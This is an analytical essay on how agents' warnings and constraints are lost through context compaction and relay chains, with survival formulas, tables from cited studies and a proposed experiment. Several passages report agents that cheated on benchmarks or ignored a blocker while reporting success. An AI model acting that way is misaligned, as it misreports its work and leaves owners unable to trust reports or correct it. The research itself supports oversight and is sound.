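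The two studies are therefore compatible. A benchmark score mostly measures whether the agent finished the job, and the agent can usually recover the information it needs for that. Wang and colleagues measured whether the agent still knew the limits on how to do the job. In the migration example, an agent could compact its history ten times, still complete the migration correctly from the scripts on disk, and report success. If the backups turned out to be fine, no one could tell from the result that the agent had ignored the blocker.

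The first summary lost nearly as many rules as the next nine combined (0.92 against 1.01). Liu's chains showed a similar pattern, since agents usually kept a rule that an earlier note had stated. Summaries by Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If Opus compacted less often than the GPT models, the later summaries came mostly from models that drop more rules, which would partly explain why the average number of missing rules rose with each compaction.

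There's less evidence that the lost rules caused harm here. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating might instead have caused the rules to be lost, because an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

They also looked at 44 real sessions in Claude Code, where users had set 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them, far more than the 28.6 per cent in the GitHub test. The difference could come from the models, session length or how recently the user had given the instruction, and the studies aren't directly comparable. But the loss was again uneven. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of the instructions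 about what to leave alone.

This suggests the easy precaution of writing a blocker into a file that the agent must read before the migration, such as the migration script. The warning would then last the way the agent's other work does. None of these studies tested the idea, but it follows from their explanation.

### What the full record costs

Most agent software keeps the full record on disk but still writes each summary from the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) describes this as standard in Claude Code, Codex and several other agents, and attributes it to cost. In its example, which uses Claude Fable 5 prices, reading the full record of an 800,000-token session costs $8 and writing a new 100,000-token summary costs $5. The writing alone takes about 26 minutes, and the cost grows with the length of the session. Codex displays a warning that repeated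 compactions can make the model less accurate.

At the same prices and speed, a 2,000-token summary would cost only ten cents to write and take about half a minute, although reading the record would still cost $8. Providers also discount text that a model has recently read. The total would be lower again if the software reread the record only at each compaction, instead of at every step as in Tirmazi and colleagues' estimate.

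Giving every agent the full record costs more as the chain grows. If each of $n$ agents produces 100,000 tokens of work and reads all the earlier work once, together they read $100{,}000 \times n(n-1)/2$ tokens. For eight agents that is 2.8 million tokens, or $28 at Fable 5's price. For sixteen it would be 12 million tokens, or $120, but the chain would fail at the twelfth agent, which would have to read 1.1 million tokens when Fable 5 can read only a million at once. Liu says that keeping the record uses storage and not context. That is true for the agent that receives the note, but the agent that writes the note still has to read the record. This was easy in Liu's worlds, where a life lasted at most 60 moves, but it would often be impossible in a long job.

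Storing the record without requiring agents to read it uses few resources, but may achieve little. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The file may still help agents look up lost rules, which the scores barely measure.

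Copying only the concerns word for word would be far cheaper than either. At Fable 5's price, reading a 200-token blocker costs a fifth of a cent. But some agent has to recognise the report as a blocker before the first summary, because much of the loss occurs there.

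## How a concern's odds of arriving fall with the number of relays

Suppose the subagent's report about the untested backups passes through $n$ relays before the database owner reads anything. In the simplest model, every relay keeps the concern with the same probability $p$, the per-hop survival, and what happens at one relay has no bearing on the next. The chance that the concern survives all of them is then

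$$S(n) = p^n$$

| Per-hop survival | 1 relay | 2 relays | 4 relays | 8 relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.94 | 94% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Raising a concern's chance of surviving each relay from 0.94 to 0.99 raises its chance of arriving by five points after one relay and 31 after eight, so a developer who tests a single handoff could overlook the difference. The chance of arriving halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ relays, which is about 69 at 0.99, 11 at 0.94 and 2 at 0.70. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for the share of a user's intent lost as agents delegate work. With a loss of 3 per cent per hop, which is an example and not a measured rate, a chain of five agents loses about 14.1 per cent of the intent and a chain of ten about 26.3 per cent.

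A relay that has only the previous message can't recover what an earlier relay left out, by the data-processing inequality. If every relay could also read the subagent's original report, as the writers could in one of Liu's chains, a relay could restore a concern that the one before it had dropped. Only an omission by the last relay would then matter, so the concern's chance of arriving would stay near $p$ for a chain of any length.

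### Raising the concern and acting on it

A concern also has to enter the chain, and someone has to act on it at the end. Let $r$ be the probability that the first agent notices the problem and reports it, and $h$ the probability that whoever is in charge heeds the concern once it arrives. The chance that the concern has its effect is

$$P(n) = r\,p^n\,h$$

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) is a theory paper on messages passed from agent to agent. It similarly calculates the chance that a message survives by multiplying the first sender's probability of passing it on by a constant relay rate for each later step.

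No study gives $r$ for real concerns, so the following values are invented. Suppose $r$ is 0.6, $h$ is 0.9 and there are three relays, each with a per-hop survival $p$ of 0.94. The concern then has its effect 45 per cent of the time. Perfect relays would raise that to 54 per cent, but getting the first agent to speak up 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 67 per cent. If $p$ is 0.70, the concern has its effect 19 per cent of the time. Perfect relays would then raise that to 54 per cent, while the same change to the first agent would raise it only to 28 per cent. Whether a developer should work on the relays or the first agent therefore depends on $p$ and on the length of the chain.

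The product also determines how much an owner can infer from silence. Suppose one backup system in ten has never had a restore test, and agents always raise the concern about an untested system and never raise it falsely. With four relays at 0.99, the warning arrives 96 per cent of the time, so hearing nothing lowers the chance that the backups are untested from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. With four relays at 0.70, it lowers the chance only to 7.8 per cent. A warning that does arrive is equally good evidence in both cases.

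### Rough rates from published experiments

None of the experiments described so far reports a per-hop survival rate for concerns, but some of their figures convert into rough ones. With Zeng's weak relay, 94 per cent of the facts that were correct after the first hop were still correct after the sixth if the messages were in JSON. For the other formats the share was between 74 and 85 per cent. Five hops separate the two measurements, so the rate per hop is the fifth root:

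$$0.94^{1/5} \approx 0.99 \qquad 0.74^{1/5} \approx 0.94 \qquad 0.85^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

A half-life of $k$ hops similarly converts to a per-hop survival rate of $0.5^{1/k}$. Hedges and claims in Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article had a half-life of one hop, so their rate was 0.5 or lower. Wang and colleagues' *Facts Without Rules* reports that handoffs of at most 25 words left out 25 to 39 per cent of the restrictions, so 61 to 75 per cent survived in some form.

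Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, examined 16,082 turns that a research agent wrote immediately after receiving search results. A result counted as carried forward if the turn contained the result's web address or distinctive words from its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned only one result, the agent carried it forward 57.1 per cent of the time.

All the rates in the last column except the 0.57 are arithmetic from the published figures:

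| What the agents passed on | Published figure | Survival per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in JSON, weak relay (Zeng) | 94% left after five more hops | 0.99 |
| Facts in other formats, weak relay (Zeng) | 74–85% left after five more hops | 0.94–0.97 |
| Dates and vote count (Ghafouri and Ferrara) | half-life of 7–57 hops | 0.91–0.99 |
| Restrictions, 25-word limit (Wang and colleagues) | 25–39% left out | 0.61–0.75 |
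| Single search results (Rong He) | 57.1% carried forward | 0.57 |
| Hedges and claims (Ghafouri and Ferrara) | half-life of 1 hop | 0.5 or lower |

These rates aren't interchangeable. Zeng's leave out the first hop, where the weak relay lost 20 per cent of the facts when it converted a brief to JSON. A chain that begins with that conversion would keep $0.80 \times 0.988^7$, or about 74 per cent, after eight hops, not the 92 per cent in the first table. The search figure probably overstates loss, because agents are right to ignore irrelevant pages. Most real reports are also longer than the 25-word limit.

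Rong He's work also suggests that a concern's chances depend on how many other findings compete with it. The paper gives the chance that an agent keeps any one of $b$ items as $r(b) = Cb^{-\delta}$, with $C = 0.571$ and $\delta = 0.34$. In a tree with $k$ layers where each agent merges $b$ items, there are $N = b^k$ findings in total, and the chance that any one of them reaches the top is

$$r(b)^k = C^k\,b^{-\delta k} = C^k N^{-\delta}$$

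Splitting the findings among more agents doesn't reduce crowding overall, because the crowding term $N^{-\delta}$ is the same however many layers there are. Each layer also multiplies a finding's chance of arriving by another 0.571. With 100 findings, the formula gives 12 per cent for one agent that reads everything and 7 per cent for two layers of ten. These percentages are too uncertain to use for concerns, partly because $C$ is based on whether an agent mentioned a result in its next turn, while $\delta$ is based on whether it ever used the result. But the formula suggests that relays that merge reports may do worse than relays that forward one.

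### Where a single rate fails

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains had about a third of their 26 items left after 20 hops and still had 34 per cent after 100, so no constant survival rate per hop fits both figures. The rate that fits the 100-hop figure, $0.34^{1/100} \approx 0.989$, would leave 81 per cent after 20 hops. The rate that fits the first 20 hops, about 0.947, would leave 0.4 per cent after 100, or about a tenth of one item, whereas the chains kept nearly nine.

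Zeng's strong relay shows the same problem on a smaller scale. With key-value lines it lost 2.7 points, all at the first hop. Averaging that loss over six hops gives about 0.45 per cent per hop, which would put a twelve-hop chain at 94.7 per cent instead of near 97.3.

A single rate doesn't hold across systems either. Rong He used 1,012 of the labelled traces that Cemri and colleagues published, and counted how many times one agent briefed another in each. If every brief independently has a probability $q$ of going wrong, the chance that a run with $m$ briefs contains a failure is $1-(1-q)^m$, which should rise with $m$. Within the framework Magentic, it clearly did. But annotators found misalignment between agents in 63.2 per cent of MetaGPT's runs, which had a median of four briefs, and in 60.0 per cent of Magentic's, which had a median of 17. The paper therefore gives each framework $f$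 its own baseline failure rate $\alpha_f$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-\alpha_f)(1-q)^m$$

This gives $1-q = 0.939$, or about one misunderstood brief in sixteen. Four briefs at that rate would cause failures in only 22 per cent of runs, and MetaGPT's baseline of 0.525 accounts for the rest. The 0.939 depends almost entirely on Magentic, the only framework with a clear trend. Rong He also notes that a run that goes wrong tends to loop and record more briefs, which makes each brief look more dangerous than it is. The rate measures misunderstood assignments, not lost concerns, but it shows that two systems with the same number of relays can have very different odds.

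### Stable items and fragile ones

A better description of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains is that some items are stable and others fragile. If a share $a$ of the items always survives and the rest survive each hop with probability $q$, the share left after $n$ hops is

$$S(n) = a + (1-a)\,q^n$$

The next table compares this with the constant rate, using $a = 0.34$ and $q = 0.8$. Published values exist only for hops 20 and 100, so $q$ is a guess, and any value below about 0.85 fits roughly as well.

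| Hops | Constant rate of 0.989 | Stable and fragile items | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 87% | |
| 4 | 96% | 61% | |
| 8 | 92% | 45% | |
| 20 | 81% | 35% | about a third |
| 100 | 34% | 34% | 34% |

In this model, the average per-hop survival rate rises along the chain even though no relay gets better, because the fragile items are mostly lost early. The rate is 0.87 at the first hop, 0.94 at the eighth and above 0.99 at the twentieth. A rate measured late in a chain is therefore a poor estimate of the odds that a concern that has just entered it will survive a hop.

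Averaging survival rates before raising them to a power causes a related mistake. Suppose half of all concerns have a per-hop survival rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.50. The average rate is 0.745, which predicts that 31 per cent survive four relays. The correct figure is 51 per cent, the average of 96 per cent for the first half and 6 per cent for the second. More concerns survive than the average rate predicts, but few from the second half reach the person in charge.

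Zeng's error test gives some support for this pattern. The weak relay dropped the owner's name in 18 per cent of chains over the first three hops. Where the name survived, the relay dropped it over the next three hops in no more than 14 per cent of the unaltered branches, whatever the format. Part of the improvement arises because the formats that lose names most often made up a smaller share of the surviving chains.

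A curve may also flatten because the message has become short. Ghafouri and Ferrara's messages ended at about 50 words, and an agent asked for the important parts of a message that short has little left to cut. In that case, a new concern that enters after hop 20 might also be fairly safe. It would face the same losses as one that entered at the start if the survivors lasted because of something about the items themselves.

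### Binding, mentioned and gone

For blockers, a model with three states is more useful than one with only two, kept or lost. A concern is binding if it still forbids the action, mentioned if the message refers to it without forbidding anything, and gone if the message no longer contains it. The two-state model can't describe a warning that later agents repeat as advice, and Sun and colleagues' damaged handoffs included many such warnings. Seven of the 64 handoffs they used for repairs contained all four parts of the blocker, but only three of them counted as preserving it.

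Let a binding concern stay binding at each hop with probability $\beta$ and become a mention with probability $\mu$, and let a mention remain a mention with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise the concern disappears. Assume that a mention never becomes binding again. After $n$ hops,

$$B(n) = \beta^n \qquad M(n) = \mu\,\frac{\beta^n - \gamma^n}{\beta - \gamma}$$

The second expression adds up the ways to end as a mention, one for each hop at which the weakening could have happened. With invented values of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.90:

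| Relays | Binding | Mentioned | Gone | Still in the message in some form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% | 11% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 78% |
| 8 | 17% | 39% | 44% | 56% |

After four relays, 78 per cent of messages contain the word "restore", so a search for it would count the concern as present in nearly twice as many messages as still forbid the migration.

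The chance $h$ that a warning is heeded now depends on whether it arrives as a mention or as a binding concern. In Wang and colleagues' wording test, GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 44 of 48 attempts when the handoff said "use discretion" and in 2 of 48 when it said "do not disclose", according to the detector that also catches paraphrases. If these rates applied to blockers, $h$ would be about 0.08 for a mention and 0.96 for a binding concern. After four relays, the warning would work about 42 per cent of the time, almost always because it had stayed binding. An executor under pressure to finish a job would probably heed both kinds of warning less often.

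The assumption that mentions never regain their force is too strict. Ghafouri and Ferrara's tentative texts became more assertive over the chain, and a relay may turn a passing remark into a clear rule. Adding a probability of regaining force would be simple, but no experiment has measured any of these transition probabilities in a real chain. The closest figure comes from Sun and colleagues, whose light summary left 75 per cent of blockers active, but their chains were simulated.

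### Different rates at each boundary

Agents in a working pipeline have different jobs, so their relay rates should differ too. The formula then becomes a product of rates, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, and one low rate can cause most of the loss. Rates of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99 give 49 per cent, and raising both 0.99s to 1 would add only one percentage point.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured rates at each boundary of a four-agent pipeline. It tracked planted errors rather than concerns, but an experimenter can follow a false number from message to message. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer wrote a report of 300 to 500 words from these, and a reviewer checked the report's consistency without seeing the filings. After the researcher's stage,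 a program altered 346 numbers across 140 questions, moving dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In one version of the pipeline, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, the false numbers were present in 96.8 per cent of cases after the researcher, 92.2 after the analyst, 65.9 after the writer and 60.7 after the reviewer. (The first figure is below 100 because the scoring program misread some units.) Dividing each figure by the one before it gives survival rates per hop of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.92. Most of the loss happened when the writer chose what belonged in a short report. A constant rate of 0.86 per hop would reach the same end point, but it would overstate the loss at the analyst's and reviewer's stages and understate it at the writer's.

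Singh and Pawar's own transition probabilities measure something else, the chance that a false number gets past a check. In another version, a program compared each agent's numbers with the correct ones before passing the message on, and marked any corrections for the next agent to use. The checks caught 75.4 per cent of the errors at the first boundary, 51.7 at the second and 10.7 at the third. Subtracting from 100 gives escape probabilities of 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent. Singh and Pawar treat these as steps of a Markov process, in which each step depends only on the current state, and multiply them:

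$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

They measured a final survival of 16.2 per cent, and they attribute the gap to numbers that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

Their other figures suggest instead that the checks tended to miss the same errors. If the second and third checks had been independent of the first, they would have caught about 57 per cent of what it missed, or 14 percentage points of all errors. Together they added 1.5 points, bringing the total caught to 76.9 per cent. About 23 per cent of the errors therefore escaped all three checks, more than twice what the product predicts. The final survival rate was lower, presumably because some false numbers dropped out of the reports without any check, as they did in the unchecked pipeline. The product leaves out this effect too, so its two mistakes partly cancel and it looks more accurate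 than it is.

The corrections are the part of this experiment that most resembles a concern. The checks intervened 266 times, and only one intervention was wrong. In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7 per cent), the correction was lost at a single hop. The false number disappeared, but the next agent left a gap in the report instead of giving the correct number, even though it had been explicitly told to use the correction.

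The headline result that 23.7 per cent of errors "survive completely undetected" needs some caution. It comes from a version that ran on GPT-4o mini, and it counts errors that neither of two detectors flagged in the final report. One detector looks for wrong numbers, so it would have had nothing to flag if the writer had left a false number out. Some of the 23.7 per cent may therefore have been missing from the report.

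### When relays share a blind spot

The formula $p^n$ also requires each relay's choice to be independent of the others, which is unlikely when one model does all the relaying. Suppose an experiment finds that 70 per cent of concerns survive one relay. At one extreme, every concern has a 70 per cent chance at each relay, and 6 per cent survive eight. At the other, the model always keeps the same seven concerns in ten and drops the other three, perhaps because it treats a test that nobody ran as routine. Then 70 per cent survive eight relays. A one-hop experiment that tried each concern once would find about 70 per cent survival in both cases.

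Shared judgment therefore makes long chains safer than $p^n$ implies for concerns the model rates as important. For other concerns, it makes extra checks less useful, because a second agent running on the same model will probably overlook what the first one did. Singh and Pawar's data show such overlap even between models from different companies. Given only the researcher's output and asked to flag suspicious numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. They missed 45 of the same errors, compared with about 23 if their misses had been independent. Across all six pairings of four models, joint misses were 1.6 to 2.4 times as common as independence would imply. Two copies of one model would presumably overlap more.

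These tests measured detection, and some errors were harder for every model to spot. A dollar amount that was off by 13 per cent could still be plausible, whereas a percentage that had moved by several points often wasn't. But concerns also vary in how hard they are to spot, and the untested backups may be hard for every model to recognise as important. A developer who asked three agents to look for missing warnings therefore couldn't multiply their error rates together to estimate the chance that all three would miss one.

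### A curve that nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to track a real concern hop by hop, at several chain lengths, with current models. The closest is the three-hop test in *Facts Without Rules*, which used only two models and 12 scenarios, too few for a precise curve. Even the clearest loss, for GPT-5-mini with partial recall, has a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.60.

*EAIR* (2026) studies teams of agents in company workflows. One of its tests, with 15 episodes for each model, locates the handoff at which a wrong decision status first appears, but it doesn't track whether a warning survives. *MasDrift*, described earlier, followed restrictions from the user down through layers of supervisors to the workers. A concern usually travels up, through agents that are summarising their subordinates' work.

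### Designing the missing experiment

The experiment needs realistic concerns with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues point out that production traces with correct privacy labels aren't available, because logs don't record what people meant to keep private. Objections may be easier to collect. When a code reviewer blocks a release, for example, the record often contains both the objection and what resolved it. Researchers could rebuild such cases with new names and numbers so that no model has memorized them.

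Each case would start with a full record in which the concern is still unresolved. In some runs, the first agent would have to find the problem itself, which measures $r$. In the others, the researchers would supply the first agent's report, so that every chain starts with the same concern. Eight relays would then pass the report along, each seeing only the previous message. Each relay would have a job that the concern obstructs, such as preparing the migration, and an ordinary instruction to report what the next agent needs. A second version would ask for a complete handoff, because asking for one may explain much of the difference between Zeng's results and Ghafouri and Ferrara's.

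Researchers could test lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with one chain by copying the message at those points to a separate agent, which decides whether to go ahead. The four decisions would share their early hops, so chance differences between chains wouldn't obscure the effect of length. Several controls are necessary:

| Control | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| A program copies the concern word for word into every message | Failure to heed a concern from failure to relay it |
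| Every relay can also read the first report | Loss from rewriting earlier messages from loss caused by brevity |
| A plain fact of similar length sits beside the concern | Loss of concerns from loss of anything |
| The concern has already been resolved | Useful caution from needless stopping |
| The record contains no concern | Real warnings from invented ones |
| The concern first appears at the fourth relay | Fragile items from messages that have settled |

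A judge that doesn't know the hop number would mark each of the blocker's four parts on Wang and colleagues' scale of preserved, paraphrased, weakened or absent, and then classify the concern as binding, mentioned or gone. People should label a sample to check the judge's labels. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), which measures how claims last in discussions between agents, has a useful method for finding moved or reworded content. It compares each statement in the source with every claim an agent currently makes and keeps the best match, scored from 0 to 1. It then averages the scores, which wouldn't suit this experiment because an average of 0.5 could mean that every warning had become half as clear or that half of them had vanished. The results should instead give the share of concerns in each state after each hop, and fixed rules should determine whether the final decision was forbidden.

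Researchers need about 385 concerns ($1.96^2 \times 0.25/0.05^2$) to estimate a survival rate near 50 per cent to within five points. They need slightly more, about 430, to distinguish a constant survival rate from the mixture of stable and fragile items above. In that mixture, 87 per cent of concerns survive the first relay and 45 per cent survive eight relays. A constant rate with the same first step would leave 32 per cent after eight. With about 430 concerns, a test at the 5 per cent significance level would detect this gap 80 per cent of the time, allowing for uncertainty in the measured first step.

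Each run should use a different concern rather than repeating a few. If the outcomes of runs on the same concern have a correlation of 0.5, then 43 concerns run ten times each give only about as much information as 78 independent ones ($430/(1+9\times0.5)$). A smaller set of repeated runs would still help measure that correlation, which is the blind spot.

With 430 concerns, each combination of model and condition requires 3,440 relayed messages and 1,720 decisions. Zeng's test of the strong relay used 3,000 graded messages, so a single researcher could afford one combination, but testing six controls on several models would need a larger budget. The first round could compare a frontier model with a cheaper one under the ordinary instruction, with the word-for-word copy and the plain fact as controls. If the frontier model loses none of the 430 concerns at the first relay, its loss rate there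 is probably below 0.7 per cent, and the longer chains would show whether it stays that low at later relays.

Plotting the logarithm of the probability that a concern survives against the number of relays would make the models easy to compare. The line is straight if all concerns are lost at the same constant rate, and it flattens if some are lost faster than others. If concerns weaken before they disappear, the line for concerns that are still binding will drop faster than the line for concerns that still appear in the message.
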